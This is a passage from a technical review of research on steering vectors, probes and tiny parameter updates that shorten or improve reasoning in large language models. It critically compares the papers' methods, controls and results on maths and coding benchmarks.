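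The activation at a blank line directly determines the next word, so S may mostly make "Wait" and "Alternatively" less likely. Chen and colleagues compared steering with a penalty that only lowers the scores of such words. In QwQ-32B, the penalty gave 92.1 percent on MATH with 3,150 tokens, almost the same as SEAL. On programming problems it gave 81.5 percent, so it produced most of the gain there too. In the smallest model, the penalty lowered the programming score slightly, while SEAL raised it. The penalty also made the models reflect more often using different words, while steering reduced those reflections too. S therefore affects more than a few words, but in the largest model this made little difference to accuracy.

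### Predicting the length from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model's activations can predict the length of its reasoning before the reasoning begins. They trained a linear regression to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning. On MATH problems not used to fit the regression, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one model it was 0.84, which means the predictions accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in length.

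Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. A simpler explanation could be that harder problems need longer reasoning, and the wording of a problem often shows how hard it is. A regression on the words alone might do nearly as well at predicting length, as Nabi's word classifier did at telling reasoning questions from recall questions. Sheng and colleagues did not make that comparison.

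Their steering vector is based on problem difficulty rather than reasoning length. MATH grades its problems from 1 to 5, and they subtracted the average activation for level 1 from the average for each higher level. The four resulting vectors had cosines of around 0.99 with one another, and the vectors for harder levels were longer. Subtracting the same average from all four makes them somewhat similar automatically, but if the five averages were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosines would be only about 0.5. The difficulty of MATH problems therefore seems to lie close to a single line in these models.

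Sheng and colleagues then added λ times the average of the four vectors at every layer and token. Each cell below gives the average number of reasoning tokens on GPQA, then the accuracy in percent.

| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 1,022 / 5.7 | 5,251 / 22.3 | 6,998 / 33.9 | 7,876 / 40.2 | 8,380 / 40.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 886 / 15.4 | 3,910 / 23.2 | 6,366 / 50.8 | 5,927 / 51.6 | 5,137 / 50.2 |
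| Distilled Qwen 32B | 266 / 17.4 | 1,613 / 19.1 | 5,881 / 55.8 | 6,810 / 59.8 | 7,274 / 54.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 / 48.4 | 7,368 / 59.4 | 8,088 / 60.6 | 8,763 / 60.2 | 9,863 / 55.9 |

A negative λ shortened the reasoning in every model. But in the three distilled models, accuracy fell below the 25 percent that guessing would give, so the vector must often have kept them from producing a usable answer. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a positive λ also shortened the reasoning, and accuracy hardly changed. So the number of tokens doesn't always rise with the projection onto this direction.

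On three maths benchmarks, a moderate positive λ raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. On a code-execution task from LiveCodeBench, however, a λ of −0.2 cut the smallest distilled model's reasoning from 4,682 to 1,972 tokens and raised its accuracy from 8.7 to 26.3 percent. Sheng and colleagues found that this model's overlong answers tended to stop following the instructions or reach the length limit.

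Steering also changed the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. A negative λ made this marker more likely, so the vector might work only by changing when the model stops. To test this, Sheng and colleagues multiplied the marker's score by a constant instead of steering. With a factor of 0.8, accuracy fell to almost zero in all five models, and most of them wrote far more than before. They conclude that the change in the marker's score is a result of the planning, not its cause.

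However, multiplying the score is a crude test. If the score is 30 when the model is about to stop, a factor of 0.8 lowers it by 6, which divides the odds of stopping by about 400. A fairer comparison would add to the score the same small amount that steering adds.

### Fast and slow solutions to the same problem

Changing the first word of a response can make a model's reasoning much shorter. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined how a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began its solutions to MATH problems. The 100 shortest solutions averaged 263 tokens and mostly began with "To" or "First". The 100 longest averaged 24,389 tokens and began with "Okay" or "Alright". When the researchers made the model start with "To", it used 5.4 times fewer tokens on average across four benchmarks and kept 60 percent of its accuracy. The evidence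 on feature 8629 does not include a similar test with "Let".

To build their steering vector, Lin and colleagues paired a fast and a slow correct solution to the same problem. They used only the opening steps and cut the slow solution to about the length of the fast one, so that the vector would not just encode how much the model had written. They then computed the differences between the paired solutions' activations, reversed the sign of half of them, and took the first principal component. The reversal brings the average difference close to zero, so principal component analysis, which subtracts the average, doesn't remove what the differences share.

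They added α times this vector at every token in a block of late layers. A positive α speeds up the reasoning and a negative α slows it down. The table shows the average change in accuracy (in percentage points) and in the number of tokens across MATH, the 2024 AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | α = −4 | α = 4 | α = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | +1.7, 21% more tokens | −1.1, 15% fewer | −11.2, 60% fewer |
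| Distilled Qwen 32B | +2.0, 32% more tokens | −3.3, 26% fewer | −24.9, 82% fewer |
| QwQ-32B | +1.0, 10% more tokens | −0.2, 11% fewer | −3.4, 24% fewer |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.2, 8% more tokens | −1.4, 6% fewer | −3.1, 19% fewer |

This looks like a trade-off between accuracy and length, whereas SEAL raised accuracy while shortening the reasoning. On MATH, with sampling in the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, SEAL used 19 percent fewer tokens and gained 1.6 points, while the vector from fast and slow solutions, at α = 4, used 18 percent fewer and lost 1.5 points. These differences are small and come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the effect on accuracy depends on which part of the reasoning a vector removes.

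Lin and colleagues also changed the length of the reasoning without a vector. Appending "Wait" three times to the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning added about 8,050 tokens and lowered average accuracy by 0.65 points. Steering with α = −4 added only 2,100 tokens and raised average accuracy by 2.0 points. To shorten the reasoning, they cut unsteered reasoning off at the length of the steered reasoning and asked for the final answer. This scored 8 to 11 points lower on average than steering, depending on α. The vector must therefore change how the model writes its solution as well as the solution's length. They did not compare the vector with a random one of the same magnitude.

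### Removing noise from the vector

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, report that a single direction captures a model's tendency to overthink and that moving activations along it eases the problem. They start from a difference in means v between verbose and concise answers to the same prompts. They then project it onto a subspace with few dimensions, which they find by principal component analysis:

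v′ = UUᵀv

where the columns of U are the leading components. This can remove a lot of noise. Suppose the true difference has length 1, and each of 4,096 coordinates has a random error of about 0.02. The errors together have a length of about 1.3, so there is more noise in v than signal. In a subspace of ten dimensions, only about 0.06 of noise remains. The projection helps only if the true difference lies mostly in that subspace. Activations may vary most with the subject of a question, in which case the leading components could miss part of what distinguishes verbose reasoning from concise reasoning.

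*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), attributes the noise to the keywords. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote ten new continuations from the same text at each of 541 points where SEAL's rules had found reflection or transition. The behaviour did not reliably recur at 93.3 percent of the points, and on average it appeared in only about one continuation in six. Most of these activations therefore did not commit the model to the behaviour, so their average contains a weak signal.

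Zhuang and colleagues keep only the points where at least eight of the ten continuations show the behaviour. They also remove the four directions along which activations vary most between questions, to filter out the questions' content. In their mathematical model, keeping only these points makes the signal in the average about five to six times stronger. But only about 36 of the 541 points pass the filter, so the average is also noisier, by a factor of √(541/36) ≈ 3.9 if the errors are independent. Under these assumptions, filtering would raise the vector's signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.5.

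The improved vector still scored higher than the SEAL vector. On 500 MATH problems, the model scored 60.8 percent without steering, 67.2 percent with a prompt that asked for less reflection, 73.4 percent with SEAL and 78.4 percent with the improved vector. The improved vector also beat SEAL by 5 to 6 points in two related models, without being extracted again for either. Answers averaged 10.3 reflection keywords with SEAL and 10.7 with the improved vector, compared with 39.1 without steering, so the extra five points can't come from suppressing more of those words.

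The gains over the unsteered model are less convincing, because Zhuang and colleagues used greedy decoding and limited every answer to 4,096 tokens. In the SEAL experiments, the same model's unsteered greedy answers to these problems averaged 4,526 tokens. Many of the unsteered answers in Zhuang and colleagues' test must therefore have hit the limit, so any method that shortens answers would raise the score. Sheng and colleagues used sampling, allowed up to 16,384 tokens, and measured 82.8 percent for this model without steering, which is higher than Zhuang and colleagues' best steered result.

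*Reflection Steering* (2026) also purifies its direction, then removes a limited part of each activation's projection onto that direction instead of adding a vector. This cut reasoning tokens by an average of 16.9 percent across three Qwen models and two benchmarks.

### Replacing the constant shift

Adding even a noise-free vector moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, object that this matches only the average of the verbose activations to that of the concise ones. If verbose activations range from −2 to 2 along some coordinate and concise ones from 3 to 5, adding 4 to the verbose ones gives the right average but leaves them ranging from 2 to 6. Activations near the ends of that range may be unlike any that occur in concise reasoning.

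Their method, FlowSteer, learns a different movement for each starting point. In training, it pairs a verbose activation x₀ with a concise one x₁ and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

A small network takes xₜ and t, a number between 0 and 1, as input and learns to predict x₁ − x₀. The lines from x₀ to x₁ for many pairs pass close to any given point, so the network learns the average of their directions there, and this average varies from point to point. To steer, FlowSteer starts from the model's current activation and follows the predicted directions in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

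Some activations got stuck in regions where the predicted movement was close to zero, so Li and colleagues added a second push:

g(x) = Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − x) − Σ₀⁻¹(μ₀ − x)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages of the verbose and concise activations and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the activations spread. If the two spreads were equal, x would cancel out and leave Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which is again one fixed vector. This part of the method therefore depends on the activation only to the extent that the two spreads differ.

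By the paper's own measure, FlowSteer matched the concise activations about 5.4 times as closely as a constant shift did. The tests covered five benchmarks and models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. FlowSteer's typical advantage was smaller than its best result, in which it was 6.0 points more accurate than the next-best method and used 14.5 percent fewer tokens.

A trained network can do everything a fixed vector can and more, so its success doesn't prove that controlling the amount of reasoning requires several directions. Varying the strength along one direction might be enough. Lin and colleagues tested this by estimating each token's difficulty from how much the predictions of earlier layers differ from those of the final layer. When the difficulty jumps, their method sets the steering strength α to −4 to slow the model down, then raises it step by step to 4. Across four models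 and four benchmarks, this improved accuracy by an average of 1.3 points and used an average of 8.6 percent fewer tokens. No constant strength they tested did so as consistently.

In another test, the steering strength was set to either −4 or 4 at random for each token. In the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, this random version was 0.3 to 1.3 points less accurate than the adaptive one and used 24 to 34 percent more tokens. But it used the slow setting half the time, while the adaptive version uses it only when the difficulty jumps, so much of the difference in tokens could come from the average strength. A better control would slow the model down as often as the adaptive version does, but at random moments.

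*CATS* gives another reason to treat some kinds of redundant text differently from others. Some kinds, such as a drift in the logic, harm the final answer, while repetition only wastes tokens. A single direction that shortens reasoning can't separate the two.

### What a change in length proves

A vector can shorten a chain of thought and keep accuracy constant without changing how the model works out its first answers. Suppose a model first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 15 incorrectly, and runs out of tokens before answering the other 5. It then checks its answers, correcting 6 wrong ones but changing 2 right ones to wrong, for a final score of 84. If a vector removes all the checking and changes nothing else, the model keeps its 80 right answers, and it may now finish the other 5 questions and get 4 of them right. The score is again 84, with far fewer tokens and fewer uses of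 "wait".

To check for this, researchers could find where each chain first reaches an answer and compare the accuracy of the steps before that point, with and without steering. If the accuracy is the same, the vector has only changed what the model writes after its first answer. They should also repeat the test with a much higher token limit. Long answers are also an unreliable sign of good reasoning. When He and colleagues suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B, the answers stayed long but accuracy collapsed.

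The vectors derived from step types, from difficulty levels, and from fast and slow solutions all change the length of the reasoning, but they may be different directions. All three exist for the same distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it would be easy to measure their cosine similarities at a shared layer. High similarities would support a common direction for the amount of reasoning. Low similarities would not rule out a shared mechanism, because different vectors can act on the same later computation. To test for one, researchers could ablate one direction and check whether the other two vectors still change the length.

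## Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A vector computed from averages can fail because it is noisy, comes from a poor contrast, or was added at the wrong layer, so its failure doesn't show that adding a constant vector is too simple a way to improve reasoning. Training the vector directly to produce correct answers is a fairer test. If a trained vector doesn't help either, as in the toy model of Nwadike and colleagues, poor extraction can't be the reason.

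Success is harder to interpret, because training reinforces any change that raises the reward. For example, a vector might make the model state its answer in the required format or start with a better first word.

### One trained vector per layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all of a model's weights and added one learnable vector s to the residual stream at the end of each layer l:

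h′⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁾ + s⁽ˡ⁾

During training, the model writes several solutions to each maths problem. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer inside a typeset box, and 0 otherwise. As in GRPO, training makes solutions that score above the average more likely. If one of four solutions is right, the average is 0.25, so the right one gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. These weights are used to update only the vectors, rather than the whole model as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

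The table shows accuracy in percent before training, with the trained vectors, and, in brackets, after reinforcement learning on all the weights (full fine-tuning). Sinii and colleagues trained separately for each benchmark.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 → 73.8 (78.9) | 1.5 → 51.4 (44.5) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 → 79.9 (86.5) | 28.7 → 65.3 (70.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 70.4 (76.5) | 0.8 → 22.1 (27.4) |
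| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 → 87.2 (87.2) | 32.5 → 50.8 (52.4) |

The vectors achieved about 80 percent or more of the gain from full fine-tuning in all eight cases. In the final version of the paper, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) report that the vectors add about 0.0016 percent to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. For Llama, that is 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so the result is evidence about 32 directions rather than a single one.

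The final version covers seven models of up to 14 billion parameters, with harder training problems and six maths benchmarks. According to the conference poster, *Think small*, the vectors scored within one point of full fine-tuning for six of the seven models. The exception was the Llama base model, which averaged 9.1 percent with the vectors and 11.5 percent after full fine-tuning. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for an image generator.

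Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills already present in the base model. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. But Shih and colleagues showed, in tests of Function Vectors, that a vector can also change an answer without recreating the model's normal state for the task.

### How much of the gain is format

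Some of the scores before training are too low to measure ability fairly. Llama-3.1-8B got 1.1 percent on GSM8K and 0.8 percent on MATH, but Venhoff and colleagues measured 37.8 and 27.8 percent for the same base model. Many answers marked wrong were probably correct but not in a box. If so, about half of the gain on GSM8K comes from formatting. On MATH, neither the vectors nor full fine-tuning raised the model above the 27.8 percent that Venhoff and colleagues measured for the base model. The comparison is rough because the prompts and generation methods differed.

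In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the vectors raised accuracy on GSM8K from 66.0 to 87.2 percent. Mehrafarin and Konstas got 85 percent from LLaMA 3.1 8B with a chain-of-thought prompt, so the vectors raised accuracy little more than a good prompt would.

Sinii and colleagues found that the Llama base model scored 22.8 percent on MATH with vectors trained on GSM8K, slightly more than with vectors trained on MATH itself. The vectors had therefore learned something that applies to both kinds of problem. This could be a general habit of careful working, or it could be the answer format. Training another set of vectors with a reward for any boxed answer, right or wrong, would distinguish between these explanations.

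### A vector at a single layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each vector separately so that vectors at different layers could not work together. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six maths benchmarks. The cell for Llama with vectors at every layer under greedy decoding is blank because the paper only repeats the sampling result there.

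| Setting | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, a single vector achieved 70 to 87 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning at each of 25 of Qwen's 28 layers. In Llama, a vector at the best layer achieved 88 percent. Choosing the best layer on the test problems inflates these figures slightly, but the result for Qwen hardly depends on which layer is chosen.

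Vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen were an exception, producing less than a quarter of the gain. Sinii and colleagues traced this to the normalization at the start of layer 25, which limited the vector's effect. When they trained a vector just after this normalization, they recovered most of the gain. So even a trained vector can fail at a layer for reasons unrelated to how the model represents reasoning.

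Much of the gain with sampling also comes from raising the probability of the most likely next token. Sampling sometimes draws an unlikely token, and one bad token can spoil a long solution. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, and it raises Llama's accuracy from 11.7 to 21.5 percent without any training, which is two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning with sampling. With greedy decoding, four of Qwen's single-layer vectors beat the vectors trained at every layer. Sinii and colleagues suggest that a single vector acts on the right mechanisms but can't raise the probability of the most likely token enough by itself.

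### Vectors that change the first word

A vector at the last layer can't affect any further processing. It changes the log-odds between two tokens by the same amount in every context, as the formula for the last layer showed. In Qwen, this vector favoured the token "To" most, with a cosine similarity of 0.37.

Although the vector is the same for every token, it mostly affected the first word of the output, because a fixed change in log-odds changes a token's probability most when the token is already plausible. If the vector adds 3 to the log-odds of "To", for example, it multiplies the odds by about 20. This raises a probability of 10 percent to 69 percent, but a probability of 0.01 percent to only 0.2 percent.

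Sinii and colleagues then added "To" to the end of each prompt without changing the activations. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. But the effect of a first word depends on the model. In the distilled Qwen model that Lin and colleagues studied, starting with "To" made the reasoning shorter and less accurate.

In Llama, the last-layer vector mostly raised the probability of "Step" as the first word. Adding "Step" to the prompt also helped. With greedy decoding, adding the word worked better than the vector, which barely changed the score. One likely reason is that the vector also disturbs every later token.

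Without any trained vector, the first word and greedy decoding together would raise Qwen's score from 14.3 to about 35 percent. With greedy decoding, the median single-layer vector scored about 40 percent and the best 43.9 percent. The vectors' other effects therefore account for only five to nine of the nearly 30 points between the best steered result and the original model with sampling.

### Acting through the last MLP

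The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer has a larger effect, and only the last layer processes it. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points in the last layer to find out which part matters. When the vector skipped the whole layer, it did about as well as the last-layer vector. When it skipped only the attention module and entered the MLP directly, it kept more than half of its gain.

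Adding it to just one attention head's values, the vectors that the head averages over tokens, recovered the rest. But this doesn't mean that the vector changes where the head gets its information. If a head gives token j the weight aⱼ, and a matrix W turns activations into values, adding s to every activation gives

Σ aⱼ(hⱼ + s)W = Σ aⱼhⱼW + sW

because the weights add up to 1. Leaving aside normalization, the head therefore just adds another fixed vector, sW, whatever the text is. A vector trained directly at the input to the MLP scored 38.8 percent, compared with 36.9 percent for the original.

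The MLP is nonlinear, so the vector's effect depends on the context. Besides promoting "To" at the start, the vector made "calculations" more likely in a place where the model would have written "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early. It also promoted line breaks and the symbols that open Python comments. In Llama, the vector kept about 70 percent of its gain when it skipped attention, and no single attention head accounted for the rest.

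### Similar results from different directions

Training a vector at any one of many layers works, which suggests that the change needed for better answers is simple. Perhaps all the vectors set the same internal variable. If so, the shift caused by an early vector should resemble the vector trained at a later layer when it reaches that layer.

Sinii and colleagues subtracted the activations without steering from those with steering, then compared the resulting shift with the vectors trained at other layers. The shift from Qwen's layer 14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one trained at layer 20. In the first half of Llama, the similarity was below 0.3 even between neighbouring layers.

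The shifts also varied more from token to token in later layers. The average cosine between a token's shift and the mean shift fell from 0.96 one layer after Qwen's layer 0 to 0.31 by layer 25. Sinii and colleagues conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different learned mechanisms.

However, the effects became more alike at the end of the network, where the average shifts from all of Qwen's layers except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. This may be because training rewarded the same thing for every vector.

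A low cosine doesn't rule out a shared component either. As in the earlier toy example, the vectors may differ only along directions that don't affect the model's output. To test this, researchers could steer at layer 14 while ablating the layer 20 vector's direction at layer 20. If the gain disappeared, the two vectors would share the component that produces it.

Researchers can also test whether a direction is unique by training new vectors at right angles to it. Sinii and colleagues trained two more vectors at Qwen's layers 14 and 15, each at right angles to the earlier ones, and accuracy fell with each new vector. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller decline. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 67.5 percent on science questions with the first set of vectors and 62.0 percent with the eighth, whose vectors were at right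 angles to all the earlier ones at the same layer.

The two experiments differ because Cai and colleagues used vectors at several layers at once and trained them to imitate a version of the model already trained by reinforcement learning, rather than to earn a reward. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has only one direction that improves reasoning.

### A single direction with a variable strength

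On most of the tasks tested, Cai and colleagues' vectors recovered more than 85 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. The vectors did much worse when the model they were meant to imitate had been trained without reinforcement learning, which fits the difference Venhoff and colleagues found between reinforcement learning and distillation.

A fixed vector also did worse near the output. Cai and colleagues therefore tried a version that keeps one direction but lets its strength depend on the activation:

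h′ = h + σ(a · h) b

where b is the direction, a is a second trained vector, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets the strength. This improved the results at all four late layers they tested, while a constant strength with the same number of parameters did not. In late layers, the strength was usually close to 0 or 1, so the vector was mostly either off or fully on. A failure of constant steering there can therefore mean that the direction is useful at some tokens and harmful at others.

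The effective directions lay mostly outside the subspace in which activations vary most. If this also holds for overthinking, Huang and colleagues' method could discard useful parts of a vector, because it keeps only the components with the most variation.

These results don't establish that a model represents reasoning as one direction. A vector added at a single layer can improve answers if later layers make use of the change in activations. For the direction to represent reasoning, it would also have to be possible to read reasoning from it, and the model would have to need it in order to reason. Sinii and colleagues did not test their single-layer vectors for either property.

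### Moving vectors between related models

Sinii and colleagues also added the vectors trained for one model to other models in the same family, at every layer. The table shows the gain from these transferred vectors as a share of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors.

| From → to | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → instruction-tuned | 94% | 55% | 74% |
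| Instruction-tuned → base | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Base → maths version | 36% | 32% | |
| Maths version → base | 32% | 74% | |
| Maths version → instruction-tuned | 31% | −34% | |

They take this as a sign that further training largely preserves the directions. But the percentages can be misleading when the gain is small. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 3.1 points from its own vectors, so the −34 percent is a loss of one point.

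The 74 percent figure for Llama depends on the prompt template, the fixed text around each problem. With the base model's template, the instruction-tuned model scored 3.3 percent without vectors and 17.0 percent with the base model's vectors. With the template from the main experiments, it scored 11.8 percent without vectors and 11.7 percent with them. The transferred vectors may therefore have mainly helped the model cope with an unfamiliar template.

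### Learning with 13 parameters

Even a single steering vector contains thousands of numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the original matrix, P₁ to Pₙ are fixed random matrices, and only the numbers v₁ to vₙ are trainable. Many matrices throughout the model can share these numbers.

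Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. When Morris and colleagues instead trained the model to copy written solutions, it reached only 83 and 84 percent. They suggest that copying requires a model to store many irrelevant details of the solutions, while a reward only indicates which answers were right.

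The size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives the untrained model 88.2 percent on GSM8K. In that table, training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the score by only 3.6 points, to 91.8 percent. The untrained model's two scores, 76 and 88.2 percent, presumably differ because of the prompt or the scoring, which could also account for most of the 15-point gain. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. Across six benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 parameters and to 55.2 percent with full fine-tuning.

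Thirteen 16-bit numbers can store 208 bits, or about one bit for every 36 of the 7,500 problems in GSM8K's training set, so they can't contain the solutions. The random matrices contain no information about maths, and the trained model runs without help from a reasoning model, unlike the hybrid of Venhoff and colleagues. Almost everything the model needs to solve the problems must therefore already be in its original weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses such tiny updates to derive mathematical guarantees about performance on new problems.

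This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can draw on existing abilities, but not that these abilities lie along one direction. TinyLoRA changes weights, and a changed weight affects activations differently depending on the input. Even a single trained number can therefore shift different activations in different directions.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may only change the model's style, such as by making its answers longer. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. One explanation they consider is that Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining. If so, a tiny update to Qwen would partly bring out familiarity with the benchmark, and the Llama results would better show how much reasoning such an update can bring out.

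## Directions for correct reasoning and for using the written steps

A vector trained for reward can raise accuracy by changing the answer format or the first word, but a direction for correct reasoning would have to make the steps themselves more likely to be valid. Researchers have had much more success reading correctness from a model's activations than improving it by steering.

### Reading whether an answer is right

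Reasoning models often reach several answers before they settle on one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict which of these intermediate answers are correct. They used five distilled DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B, and cut each chain of thought where a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer in each piece and compared it with the true one. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the last layer's activation at the end of each piece. The classifier could have a hidden layer, but in many cases a linear probe did about as well.

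The table shows AUROC for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic problems.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on GSM8K and MATH worked well on each other's problems but were not much better than guessing on logic. The probe trained on logic ranked maths answers fairly well, but its probabilities for them were off by 17 to 31 percentage points on average. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) points out that directions fitted to different tasks can be almost at right angles, and that a probe may depend on one dataset's vocabulary or format. The paper's method instead uses changes in activations, which weakens surface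 features that stay the same.

Some of the signal may also come from the problem's difficulty. On MATH, the probe was 79 percent accurate at the end of a piece and already about 65 percent accurate a tenth of the way through, long before the model had written the answer. Most answers to a hard problem are wrong, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict correctness without using any information about the reasoning. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would control for difficulty.

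Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end the reasoning as soon as it gave an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being correct. This reduced the number of tokens by up to 24 percent without lowering accuracy. They conclude that the models encode correctness but fail to use it. The result shows that the information was available, but a separate program read the probe and stopped the output. The researchers did not test whether adding the probe's direction to the activations would improve the model's answers.

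Nwadike and colleagues also object that MATH was public before these models were trained, so the probe might partly detect remembered answers. They further object that the early-stopping test limited each answer to 10,000 tokens and left unfinished answers out of parts of the analysis. When they ran the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2025 AIME, 56.7 percent of its chains exceeded that limit.

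### A puzzle for testing correctness

To rule out remembered answers, Nwadike and colleagues trained a model from scratch on ChainSearch, a puzzle based on the numbers round of the television game *Countdown*. The player gets six numbers and must reach a target between 100 and 999 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them. The player can use each number only once, and every result must be a positive whole number.

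In one example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The sample solution first tries 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450. It then returns to the original numbers and computes 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425.

Nwadike and colleagues mistakenly write that 425 can't be reached after the first attempt without going back. It can, because 50 ÷ 10 = 5, 5 × 3 = 15, 15 + 10 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. The mistake matters because one of their two labels is whether the target is still reachable. If they computed that label by a complete search, only the example is wrong. Their other label, whether the final answer is correct, is less likely to be wrong because it only requires evaluating one expression.

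The model has four layers and 3 million parameters. It trained on almost 7 million random practice searches and then on about 800,000 solved puzzles. It then solved 71 percent of new puzzles. It always writes out its search, using a special word to mark when it backtracks.

The researchers looked for directions in every attention head, MLP and layer of the residual stream, and at several points in each calculation. They built the directions in three ways:

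- the weights of a linear probe for one of the two labels
- the difference in means between correct and incorrect cases
- direct optimization, which uses gradient descent to find a vector v that makes a correct final answer more likely.

If a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of a correct answer, direct optimization minimizes

L(v) = −(1/n) Σ log p(aₜ | earlier text, h + v)

The probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct better than chance early in the search, and with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. Part of this rise is expected, because the last lines of a search often show whether the result equals the target. The directions agreed only partly with one another. Agreement was best at the attention heads, where the difference-in-means vectors for the two labels still had cosine similarities of only around 0.5.

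To test steering, Nwadike and colleagues ran the model on the same 256 puzzles with and without each vector. These are some of the results for the attention heads:

| Vector | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimization | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

No setting corrected more than five answers in these tests. Steering the heads where correct and incorrect cases were furthest apart worked no better than steering random heads, and reversing the vectors did not help. Steering before every calculation, instead of only the first, changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The vectors did affect the model, since they changed how long its searches were and how often it backtracked.

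### Does the result apply to larger models?

The experiment can rule out a large improvement but not a small one. Steering with direct optimization changed eight answers, five of them for the better, and chance alone would do at least as well 36 percent of the time. An improvement of two percentage points would be only about five answers out of 256. The researchers also compared steering strengths on only 16 validation puzzles, of which the model would normally get four or five wrong, so they may have missed the best strength. But they tested 236 settings in total and found no consistent benefit.

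Direct optimization is also a weaker test than it seems, because the model's earlier text stayed fixed while the vector was trained. If that text contained a failed search, the vector was trained to make a correct answer likely anyway, and training could not reward it for causing a better search. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a new solution each time, so training rewards a vector that improves the steps. Nwadike and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning in their model.

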